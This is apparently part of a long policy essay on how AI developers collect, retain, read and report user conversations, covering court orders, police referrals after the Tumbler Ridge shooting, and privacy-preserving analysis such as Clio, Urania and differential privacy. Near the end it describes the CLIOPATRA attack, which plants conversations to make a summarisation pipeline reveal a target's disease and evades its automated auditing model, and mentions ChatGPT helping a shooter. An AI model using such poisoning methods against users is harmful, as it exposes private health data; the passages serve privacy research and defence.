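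That month, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

If these cases proceed, they could reveal full transcripts, internal warnings and the dates when staff learned of a problem, which would be far better evidence about individual failures than a news report. They would still show little about how common such failures are, because lawyers choose cases with sympathetic victims and clear records. The evidence also arrives late, and much of it may never become public if a company settles. Atherton and McGregor rightly tell editors to keep describing the underlying wrongdoing as alleged after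 a settlement without an admission, but this means some of the most important cases may never be resolved in the database.

### What remains unsettled

A common definition would make the databases easier to compare. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk systems moves towards one by seeking to align incident reporting with the OECD's framework wherever possible. But one definition is unlikely to suit both regulators and researchers, because a regulator wants a threshold high enough that it can investigate every report, while a researcher looking for early warnings also wants near misses and flaws. It may be more practical for every database to record the same basic facts, such as whether anyone was harmed, what prevented worse harm and which model version was running, so that each user can apply their own threshold.

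Protection for people who report incidents is even less developed. One possible model is US aviation, where pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. SB 53 protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but such laws do little for a contractor who sees a smaller failure or a user whose report includes an embarrassing conversation. Removing names from a report may not be enough to protect users, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify them, as Chan and colleagues warn in work cited by Rao and colleagues.

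A system built around events has no natural place for harm that appears only in aggregate, such as a slightly higher risk of an illness among millions of users. The AI Incident Database can file a study of such an effect as an issue, but that would group it with untested vulnerabilities and general concerns, as though the harm had not yet happened. A separate record type for statistical findings, with the population, comparison group and effect size, would avoid this. It would also separate estimates that cover thousands of people from records of individual cases, since the self-harm count for 2025 added the two together.

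## What user data a developer may collect, keep and read

Most of the methods described so far, such as estimating a failure rate, replaying old traffic and reconstructing an incident, need records of real conversations, and people tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else. A developer can do at least five different things with a conversation, and a good reason for one may be a poor reason for another. People who debate the use of "monitoring data" often don't distinguish between them.

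| Act | In the pharmacy example | What it adds to the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | The servers receive the message about the father's warfarin | Little, since the assistant needs the message to answer |
| Retaining | The developer stores the message after answering | A thief, a court or a future manager can get at it |
| Automated scanning | A classifier scores the message for signs of danger | A false alarm can block the customer or bring in a human reviewer |
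| Human reading | An employee reads the exchange | A stranger learns about the father's health |
| Passing on | The developer sends the exchange to police, a relative or a researcher | The developer no longer controls what happens to it |

A developer can scan a message and discard it immediately, or store messages that nobody reads. It can also collect more data than it needs to answer a user, for example by asking for a phone number so that it can recognise a banned user who returns.

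### The argument for monitoring content

The case for looking at content at all rests on three premises:

1. Developers have a duty to detect serious failures of their systems.
2. They cannot detect some of these failures without the content of conversations.
3. Someone who has a duty may use proportionate means to carry it out.
4. Developers may therefore monitor some content.

Few people would reject the first premise when the failure lies in the product. A company that never checks whether its assistant gives deadly advice is as careless as a drug maker that ignores side effects. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to track and report serious incidents.

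The objection is that such a duty tends to expand until it covers what users might do to other people. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. The comparison works for what the user writes, but less well for the replies, because the developer's own model wrote them, and a model that helps someone plan an attack has failed as a product. A duty to look for dangerous replies is therefore better justified than a duty to look for dangerous users, although one scan often does both.

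One objection to the second premise is that volunteers may supply enough data. For example, the forecasts by Williams and colleagues relied only on data from people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

Monitoring only users who volunteer may well be enough to measure how a system usually behaves, provided the volunteers resemble other users. But it can't be enough for intervening whenever a conversation goes wrong. If 40% of users opt in, and people in danger opt in at the same rate, even a perfect monitor will miss 60% of the people in danger. This argument for scanning everyone's conversations depends on the need to intervene, so a developer that only wants to measure a failure rate would have to justify it some other way.

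Most of the disagreement concerns the third premise. Developers often cite users' consent, but few people read the terms, and users cannot consent for other people. The pharmacy customer may have agreed to the assistant's terms, but her father, whose medical details she typed in, did not. Consent can therefore make monitoring fairer to the user but is not enough to make it proportionate.

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a stranger will read what they write. Many of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI to avoid worrying anyone, which they could not count on if the chatbot might alert a relative. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it sends some threats to human reviewers and sometimes to the police. But angry users may keep writing, and no developer appears to have published evidence on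 whether they stop. Showing a helpline number in the chat seems less likely to deter people than having an employee review their messages, so this concern applies mainly to having humans read messages and pass them on.

Another worry is that developers may reuse safety data for other purposes. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to detect violations and enforce its rules, including by training models for its trust and safety team. The later wording, quoted by ConductAtlas, permits "model improvement" with flagged conversations even after a user has opted out of training, and adds safety research to the permitted aims. These aims are still about safety, but they are broader. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which gives it a commercial reason to analyse the same conversations it scans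 for danger. A strict rule against using safety data for anything else would address this worry if outsiders could check that the developer followed it.

Finally, the developer itself decides whether its monitoring is proportionate, even though it has a stake in the answer. Fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to keep and report more, while storage costs, reviewers' wages and customers' objections give it reasons to do less. There is no reason to expect the resulting balance to be the best one for users.

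If the premises hold, they support automated scanning fairly directly. To justify storing a conversation for years or letting an employee read it, a developer would also have to show that scanning alone would miss something serious.

### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts storing, scanning, reading and disclosing personal data as "processing", which always needs a justification. Three of its principles matter most here. Under purpose limitation, a company must specify why it collects data and may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose. Under data minimisation, it may process only the data it needs for the specified purpose, and under storage limitation, it may keep the data only for as long as that purpose requires.

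Data minimisation suits the search for known failures. A team that counts missed drug interactions can say which conversations it needs and delete the rest. It is much harder to say what data a team needs to find a failure that nobody has listed. A developer could use that uncertainty to justify keeping everything, which would make the principle meaningless. If a regulator instead forbade open-ended searches, new kinds of failure would be found only by chance. A small random sample with a fixed deletion date is a reasonable compromise, though it will miss rare failures.

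The company also needs a legal basis for processing user data. This can be consent or "legitimate interests", which applies if the company has a genuine interest, the processing is necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Safety monitoring fits legitimate interests quite well, but when a conversation turns to health, religion, politics or sex, the GDPR also requires a further ground, such as explicit consent. This is a problem for monitoring because the conversations most worth checking for harm to vulnerable people are also the most likely to contain health data.

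When a business pays to use a developer's model, the developer usually processes the data on the business's behalf and must follow the business's instructions. If the developer also monitors for its own purposes, it may itself become legally responsible for that monitoring. The United States has no comparable general federal law, so much depends on state laws and on whether companies keep their published promises.

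In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws when it developed its early ChatGPT models, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. They said that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent, that many users did not know it trained on their chats, and that it had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data. OpenAI agreed to adopt a formal retention policy and to tell people who use ChatGPT without signing in that it may review their chats and train on them. The federal regulator considers the matter conditionally resolved, but the regulators in British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved.

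Canadian privacy regulators' findings on OpenAI concern the training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. So they don't settle whether safety monitoring is lawful, but they do suggest that a developer cannot rely on consent that users did not know they had given.

### What developers keep and who reads it

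Anthropic publishes the more detailed retention periods for consumers.

| Data from Claude's consumer products | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats, if the user allows training | 5 years |
| Chats, if the user does not | Up to 30 days |
| Chats the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Chats flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Safety classifiers' scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years |
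| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down, with associated data | 5 years |

Anthropic does not use "Incognito" chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. It may keep anonymised or de-identified data beyond these retention periods for research or statistics. It also reserves the right to keep chats when the law requires it or to combat violations.

False positives do more harm to privacy when flagged chats are kept for a long time. Anthropic can keep a flagged chat about 24 times longer than an ordinary chat from a user who has refused training. When violations are rare, even a good classifier can flag mostly harmless chats. Anthropic doesn't publish the precision of its flags, so users can't tell how often it applies the longer period to people who broke no rule. It can also keep the classifier's scores for five years longer than the chats, and nobody can check whether a score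 was right after the text is deleted.

Appeals give some indication of the error rate. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 0.4% of all bans and 11% of appeals. The true share of mistaken bans probably lies between those figures, because some wrongly banned people never appeal, and those who do appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. It is also unclear how many bans resulted from scanning conversations, since Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from an unsupported region.

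OpenAI scans content with classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that staff may review flagged content, but gives no retention periods. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, adds that trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and relevant patterns of behaviour over time, working in secure systems with limited access. One flagged message can therefore lead a reviewer to read many that no classifier flagged, but the reviewer may need that context to judge the message accurately, since an apparent threat may be a line from a screenplay.

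Hash matching is much less intrusive because it compares files with a list of known material, so nobody has to interpret a conversation. Hash matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic made to the US clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. The method can't be used to detect planned murders because there is no similar list of sentences that show somebody is about to commit one.

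Under its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini apps, Google could keep a chat for up to three years if a human reviewer had seen it, even after the user deleted it.

### When courts and governments want the records

A court can order a developer to keep user data beyond its usual retention period. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of it. The order covered consumers' deleted and temporary chats, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out retention.

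OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users who wrote these conversations had no part in the dispute, and many had expected their deleted chats to disappear within about a month.

The case weakens the common argument that retention is safe for users as long as the developer uses stored data only for safety. OpenAI did not choose the new purpose for the data, and it fought the order. A company that keeps conversations may be compelled to hand them over, whatever it has promised about their use. The business customers were exempt largely because OpenAI had no stored conversations of theirs to preserve.

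Governments ask for stored records too. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months there were 75, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of them. Requests for other records, such as account details, rose from 224 to 620 over the same period. These numbers are small for a service with more than 900 million weekly users. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) answers such requests only if they come with valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. Anthropic also promises to notify the user, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

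### A temporary chat about self-harm

Suppose someone opens a temporary chat because they don't want a record, then writes that they want to die. Scanning the message is easy to defend because the assistant has to recognise the danger to respond well. Keeping a copy is harder to defend, because it could help the developer investigate a dangerous reply but wouldn't help the person at the time. When OpenAI introduced Temporary Chats in 2024, it reserved the right to keep copies for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

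Having people read users' conversations helps only if they can do something useful in response. In 2025, OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. OpenAI has since announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if the user may need support. This seems better than telling no one or calling the police, because the user decides in advance who should know, though it does little for people who have nobody to name.

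### A child's account

A young child can't give meaningful consent, and a parent who consents on the child's behalf may want more access than is good for the child. Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's cannot, by default, read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI may notify the parents if its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and OpenAI (2025) says it shares only what parents or emergency responders need.

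That compromise requires people to read more than they would in the adult's case. A teenager may be distressed because of something a parent has done, and alerting the parents could then make matters worse, so a reviewer has to read enough of the conversation to check for this. Review also takes time, which could delay help in an emergency.

The developer must also find out which users are children. OpenAI does this by estimating users' ages, which means analysing adults' accounts too. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to publishing the error rate of these estimates. Without that rate, nobody can tell how many adults lose privacy or how many children remain unprotected.

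### A business customer with a no-retention contract

Some business customers have "zero data retention", under which a developer processes their prompts without storing them afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. The company would keep all prompts to these models, and their outputs, for at least 30 days.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company keeps user data. Someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into requests that look innocent individually, so a monitor has to compare conversations across time and accounts. A thread by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes the company's promise not to use the data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety. A commenter there objected that when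 a company uses a coding agent, "all traffic" can amount to its entire codebase.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found Anthropic's data retention requirement hard to accept. A hospital that sends patient notes to a model, for example, can't waive its patients' confidentiality. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that would send it only a narrow safety signal about business customers' use and leave zero retention in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was dropping the requirement by early September. The replacement lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers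 could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention.

Under that interim arrangement, either Anthropic accepted a gap in its detection of serious misuse to keep its customers, or the requirement to store conversations for 30 days was stricter than necessary for safety. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company has not published how many cases it caught only by comparing stored conversations. The episode also shows how much proportionality depends on bargaining power. Large companies got the rule changed within three months, while consumers who refuse to have their chats used for training still have them stored for up to 30 days.

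### A user who may be violent

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to *The Wall Street Journal*'s account in Fortune (2026).

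The shooter also had a second account. She repeatedly discussed firearms and fantasies of mass violence with ChatGPT between June 2025 and February 2026, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). In the letter, O'Leary acknowledges that OpenAI's system for detecting repeat violators missed the second account, and that the company found it only after police released her name.

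The case supports only some kinds of monitoring, although people cite it as proof that developers should monitor more. For the first account, collection, scanning and human reading all worked, but OpenAI fell short when it decided whether to pass the information on. Storing everyone's chats for longer would not have changed that decision. A separate weakness was the failure to link the first account to a second one held by the same person. Fixing that may require collecting more identifying data, such as phone numbers or device records, which would intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong.

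OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account today. A looser standard will catch more dangerous people and also send police to more harmless ones. Suppose 900 of 900 million users are planning violence, and a scanner flags 90% of them and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags 810 dangerous users and about 90,000 harmless ones. If reviewers refer 90% of the flagged dangerous users and 1% of the flagged harmless ones, the police receive 729 correct referrals and 900 mistaken ones. If a looser standard leads reviewers to refer all of the flagged dangerous users and 5% of the flagged harmless ones, the police receive another 81 correct referrals and 3,600 mistaken ones.

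Those rates are invented, and OpenAI has not published real ones. It made more than 200 referrals worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. A referral can be valuable. In Florida, OpenAI reported a man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been harassing her, and he pleaded guilty to three felonies in August, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). In this case the police could check the chats against messages the woman had saved.

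A Brazilian case is less clear. Police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The officer who reviewed the Florida records also had only the user's side. The replies could show that the user was writing fiction, or that the model had encouraged him, so leaving them out deprives the accused of context and can hide a safety failure by the developer. A developer that refers someone to the police should therefore pass on both sides of the relevant exchange, even though this discloses more.

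Mandatory reporting would take some of the decision away from developers. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that it would amplify existing concerns about surveillance, since these companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information. It could also overwhelm the police. A YouTube executive told a British inquiry in November that the authorities would be "inundated" if the site reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. That objection does not apply to a narrow duty to report credible threats.

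Courts may decide the matter first. British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026 for failing to warn the police, though no court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company (P. K. Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooter's interactions with its products, partly to learn whether ChatGPT's responses could have influenced her behaviour. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The company may have good legal grounds, but it decided not to call the police and is now resisting an outside examination of the records. That is the strongest practical reason not to leave judgments of proportionality to developers alone.

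### What excluded data does to the figures

Respecting users' choices limits what developers can measure. Williams and colleagues excluded users who had opted out, Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise and traffic from the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also excluded every conversation with an attached file. They state that their rates mostly represent the remaining "filtered slice" of traffic.

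The slice omits some situations where failures could matter most. It would exclude conversations with a product like the pharmacy's assistant, because that product would reach the model through the API. It would also exclude a patient's questions about an attached scan report.

If the study's slice makes up a share *w* of all traffic, the overall failure rate is:

overall rate = *w* × rate inside the slice + (1 − *w*) × rate outside it

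A developer that can examine only half of its conversations might measure 10 failures per 100,000 in that half. The overall rate would also be 10 per 100,000 if the other half failed at a similar rate, but 30 if the other half failed at a rate of 50. Examining ten times as many conversations from the first half would narrow the confidence interval around 10 but provide no information about the other half.

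Excluding private chats distorts an analysis more when people choose a private mode because of what they are about to write. If 10,000 of 10 million conversations concerned suicidal thoughts, and half of these took place in temporary chats, compared with a tenth of all others, an analysis without temporary chats would put the prevalence at 0.056% instead of 0.1%. It would also miss half of the conversations about suicidal thoughts, and the model's replies in those would differ from the rest if it behaves differently without memory of earlier chats.

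None of this shows that developers should override an opt-out. But most opt-outs cover both training on a user's chats and counting how often the model fails in them, and people might accept one but not the other. If developers asked about safety measurement separately, some users who refuse training would probably allow it. Developers could also run the same automated scan on included and excluded chats and compare how often it raises a flag. This would give a rough idea of the bias without anybody reading the excluded chats.

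### What NIST leaves open

Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya's warning that the law may forbid sharing activity logs without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers can also prevent it. But none of the open questions in the NIST report is about which user data anyone may collect for monitoring or who may read it.

How much privacy a prevented death is worth is a question of values that evidence won't settle. But several other disputes persist mainly because developers have not published facts they could obtain. To find out how long they need to keep conversations, they could run the same detection system on the past day, week and month of data and count the serious cases in each. If the month contains hardly more cases than the day, the argument for keeping conversations that long is weak. To learn whether monitoring discourages people from raising sensitive subjects,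 they could show a plain notice about human review to a random half of new users and compare how often the two groups raise them.

The most useful figures on police referrals would be how many accounts reviewers read for each one they refer, and what the police found afterwards. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with data on violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

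## Whether monitoring can work without exposing conversations

Many objections to keeping and reading conversations would weaken if a developer could learn about failures without showing anyone what users wrote. Several companies already have models process conversations so that analysts see only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. This works well for common subjects, but a description of a failure can reveal more about each person affected when there are few of them.

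Suppose 3 million people ask an assistant about painkillers in one month. Publishing that total exposes nobody. Of these users, 200 ask about giving ibuprofen to a relative who takes warfarin and get no warning. If the developer reports only groups of at least 1,000 users, the report will omit this failure. A minimum of 100 would allow the report to include it. With a minimum of five, the report might list a separate group for each town, and a neighbour could guess which family was involved.

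The minimum group size usually applies to a sample of conversations, which makes rare failures even harder to see. If a developer analyses 250,000 conversations and drops groups of fewer than 50, a pattern must occur about 20 times per 100,000 conversations to form its own group. Williams and colleagues put the rate of GPT-5.4's help with violent wrongdoing at 15.9 per 100,000 replies. A failure that common would produce about 40 cases in the sample, too few to form a group.

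Reporting only on large groups doesn't guarantee privacy. If everyone in a reported group has the same illness, anyone who knows that a colleague belongs to it also knows the diagnosis. Readers can also sometimes work out a count that was left out. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration.

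### Removing identifiers, and Clio's other layers

The simplest protection is to delete names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers, most of which software can detect by their format. The pharmacy customer's message contained none of these, but a relative could still recognize a woman buying ibuprofen for a father who has a bad back and takes warfarin.

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, uses several layers of privacy protection. The models that summarize conversations and describe groups of conversations have instructions to omit private details. Clio also drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and an automated audit removes descriptions that could identify a person or a small group of people.

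To measure leakage, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 5,000 conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model was right 98% of the time on a separate test of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

These figures are encouraging, but 5,000 conversations would make only about 50 groups at 100 conversations each, the size the paper assumes when estimating costs. Finding no leak in 50 groups is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 6%. The model also judged each text in isolation, without the outside knowledge that a relative or employer might have.

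### Planting secrets to see what leaks

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether descriptions of groups of conversations reveal secrets planted in the data. The data consisted of 3,000 artificial one-message conversations on 24 topics, each with a 60% chance of containing a "canary", such as a made-up email address, phone number or unique phrase. Standard software sorted the conversations into 54 groups and described each group by quoting examples from it. Mehta then searched the descriptions for exact copies of the canaries.

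Only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%), but they came from 50 of the 52 groups that contained canaries (96%). Any one user would have faced a small risk, even though almost every published description would have exposed somebody.

Mehta then dropped groups of fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, ZIP code or canary. Leakage fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. The 22 missing groups held only about 7% of the canaries, so most of the data remained visible, but rare failures are most likely to appear in small groups.

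The zero result is weak evidence that either defence works. Mehta tested them only in combination, and the deletion software knew what the canaries looked like. The test also ignores paraphrases, so a description of one recognizable person would pass if it copied no planted string. The 96% figure doesn't apply to Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

### An attack and an audit

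*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio against an attacker who adds their own conversations to influence its output. The targets were 100 invented medical chats, mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack recovered the target's disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the same facts.

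In this test, Clio's automated audit flagged none of the 163 group descriptions that gave away a disease, across four families of models. The auditing model gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Although each detail was harmless alone, the combination identified the target to someone who already knew some facts about that person.

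Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. An outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and enough of the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling. If a study samples 250,000 of 500 million conversations, the target's conversation has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included, and an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample must submit about 98,000. Scale also protected targets in the experiment. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, a cautious version of the attack named a disease for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms, but every disease it named was correct.

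Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from group descriptions it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit overlooked outside researchers, or their acquaintances, who know a study's design and could plant conversations to fit it. Anthropic's threat model covers both a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but treats them as separate people.

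These publications seem to pose little risk to an ordinary user. But much of the protection comes from leaving most conversations out of the sample, and a monitor looking for rare failures has to include them. In response to the audit, Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will hide more of the rare patterns.

### What differential privacy promises

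Clio's protections depend partly on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the published result. A procedure M, which adds random noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every set of possible results S and any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

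Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor set by epsilon (ε), apart from a small allowance for exceptions called delta (δ), such as 1 in 100,000. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular conversation is in the data. Ignoring δ, the published result could raise that to at most 2.7% when ε is 1, but to as much as 99.6% when ε is 10. The guarantee covers only what the developer publishes, so it does not stop staff from reading the original conversations. It also doesn't prevent people from applying a general finding, such as a link between a drug and an illness, to someone they know.

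Differential privacy only slightly reduces the accuracy of counting a failure that a team has already defined. At an ε of 1, the noise added to a count of 200 conversations is typically one or two, far less than the errors a grader is likely to make.

Discovering a new category is harder because its name alone might expose someone. A differentially private system can therefore publish a category found in the data only if enough records share it. Under one standard rule, with an ε of 1 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, a keyword must appear in about a dozen conversations if each conversation contributes one keyword, and in about 55 if each contributes five. Protecting all of a user's conversations together raises the threshold further. If each user can contribute 20 keywords, the threshold is about 217 users, so a failure that affects 200 people would probably stay hidden.

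These cut-offs do not rise with the amount of data, though. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations happens 100 times a day, which is above the cut-off of 55. A formal guarantee therefore doesn't rule out finding rare failures, provided the system processes all the traffic and gives similar cases the same label.

### How much detail Google's systems lose

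At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private counterpart to Clio. The system groups similar conversations with a private clustering method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops small groups. A model assigns each sampled conversation up to five keywords from a list of about 200, and the system uses noisy counts to choose the keywords that represent each group. Another model then writes a description of the group from those keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on that model leaving out private details.

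The researchers ran Urania and a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public collection of chats, then measured how many of Clio's topics Urania also found. The total ε below is the sum of the separate values used for clustering, keywords and group sizes.

| ε for clustering | Total ε | Largest factor allowed (e^ε) | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | Unlimited | Unlimited | 91% |
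| 10 | 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| 8 | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| 4 | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| 2 | 5 | About 150 | 8% |

The strictest setting lost most of the topics, cutting the number of groups from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300, and still allowed a factor of 150. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the clustering method, which placed many group centres far from any real conversation, so a better method might keep more of them. The guarantee also protects single conversations rather than users, so the ε for someone with 20 conversations in the data is 20 times as large.

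The descriptions also became vaguer. A conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Model judges preferred the private descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but Liu and colleagues suspect people would notice the lost detail. Loosening ε can't restore a detail missing from the keyword list, such as "warfarin" in the pharmacy's case.

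Even a weak privacy guarantee made the attack by Annamalai and colleagues less reliable. When they ran it against a version of Urania with Claude models and an ε of 25, 48% of the diseases it named were correct, compared with 100% against Clio. They warn that an ε this large would probably give inadequate protection in the worst case.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, recovers more detail by starting from the questions an analyst wants to answer. It sorts conversations into categories and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. Some real categories are too rare to pass the privacy cut-off, so a model proposes plausible ones to fill the gaps. With an ε of 1, SHIP's output gave correct answers to 63% of analysts' factual questions about a public set of chats, compared with 6% for Urania's.

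The comparison favours SHIP, because Urania was built for open exploration. Loosening ε to 10 did not improve SHIP's score, which suggests that the choice of categories limited the score more than the noise did. For safety monitoring, SHIP suits failures that someone can already ask about, because a model can propose "missed drug interaction" as a category but is less likely to propose a failure nobody has imagined. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unanticipated patterns to future work.

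Google has also applied Urania to real users' requests to create and edit images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes. Differential privacy is therefore practical on live data, at least for studying broad trends.

### Processing conversations in secure hardware

Secure hardware protects conversations while they are being analyzed, complementing differential privacy, which limits what the results reveal. One example is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operators cannot read. It can also produce a signed record of the program it is running, so outsiders can check the program before anyone sends it data. Clio's raw data is also kept in a restricted environment, but Anthropic's access rules let a small number of staff read it.

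Secure hardware and differential privacy work well together. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier Google system in which a model summarizes conversations inside secure hardware and only differentially private totals leave it. Without differential privacy, the hardware would still run a program whose output revealed users' private information. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program, and researchers have found security flaws in several secure hardware designs.

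### Where aggregate results are not enough

Anthropic's own practice suggests that aggregate methods are not sufficient for safety monitoring, which leaves developers with a reason to let staff read conversations. Clio uncovered a coordinated spam operation, but its best-known safety successes came with some of its privacy protections switched off. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations run without the minimum group sizes or the automated audit, and that authorized staff can trace the results back to accounts.

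Aggregate statistics cannot be used to direct help to an individual user at risk, and under differential privacy this follows from the definition. If a differentially private alarm with ε = 1 flags a person in danger 90% of the time, it must also flag that person at least 33% of the time when they have never written anything. The assistant can still respond within the conversation, for instance with a helpline number, without showing the message to anyone. But for a human to step in, somebody has to learn who the user is.

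An investigator also needs details of individual cases, because the right fix depends on the cause. Someone who knows only that about 200 customers got bad advice about painkillers cannot tell whether the model overlooked the warfarin, the pharmacy's application cut it out of the message, or the customer mentioned it too late.

Without transcripts, researchers have difficulty checking whether a count is right. In the pilot that produced the study by Shao and colleagues, outside researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well on public chats but produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. If a question asks what went wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing",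 Claude will find a fault in every conversation. Anthropic also warns that its group descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions slightly favour clear descriptions of harm.

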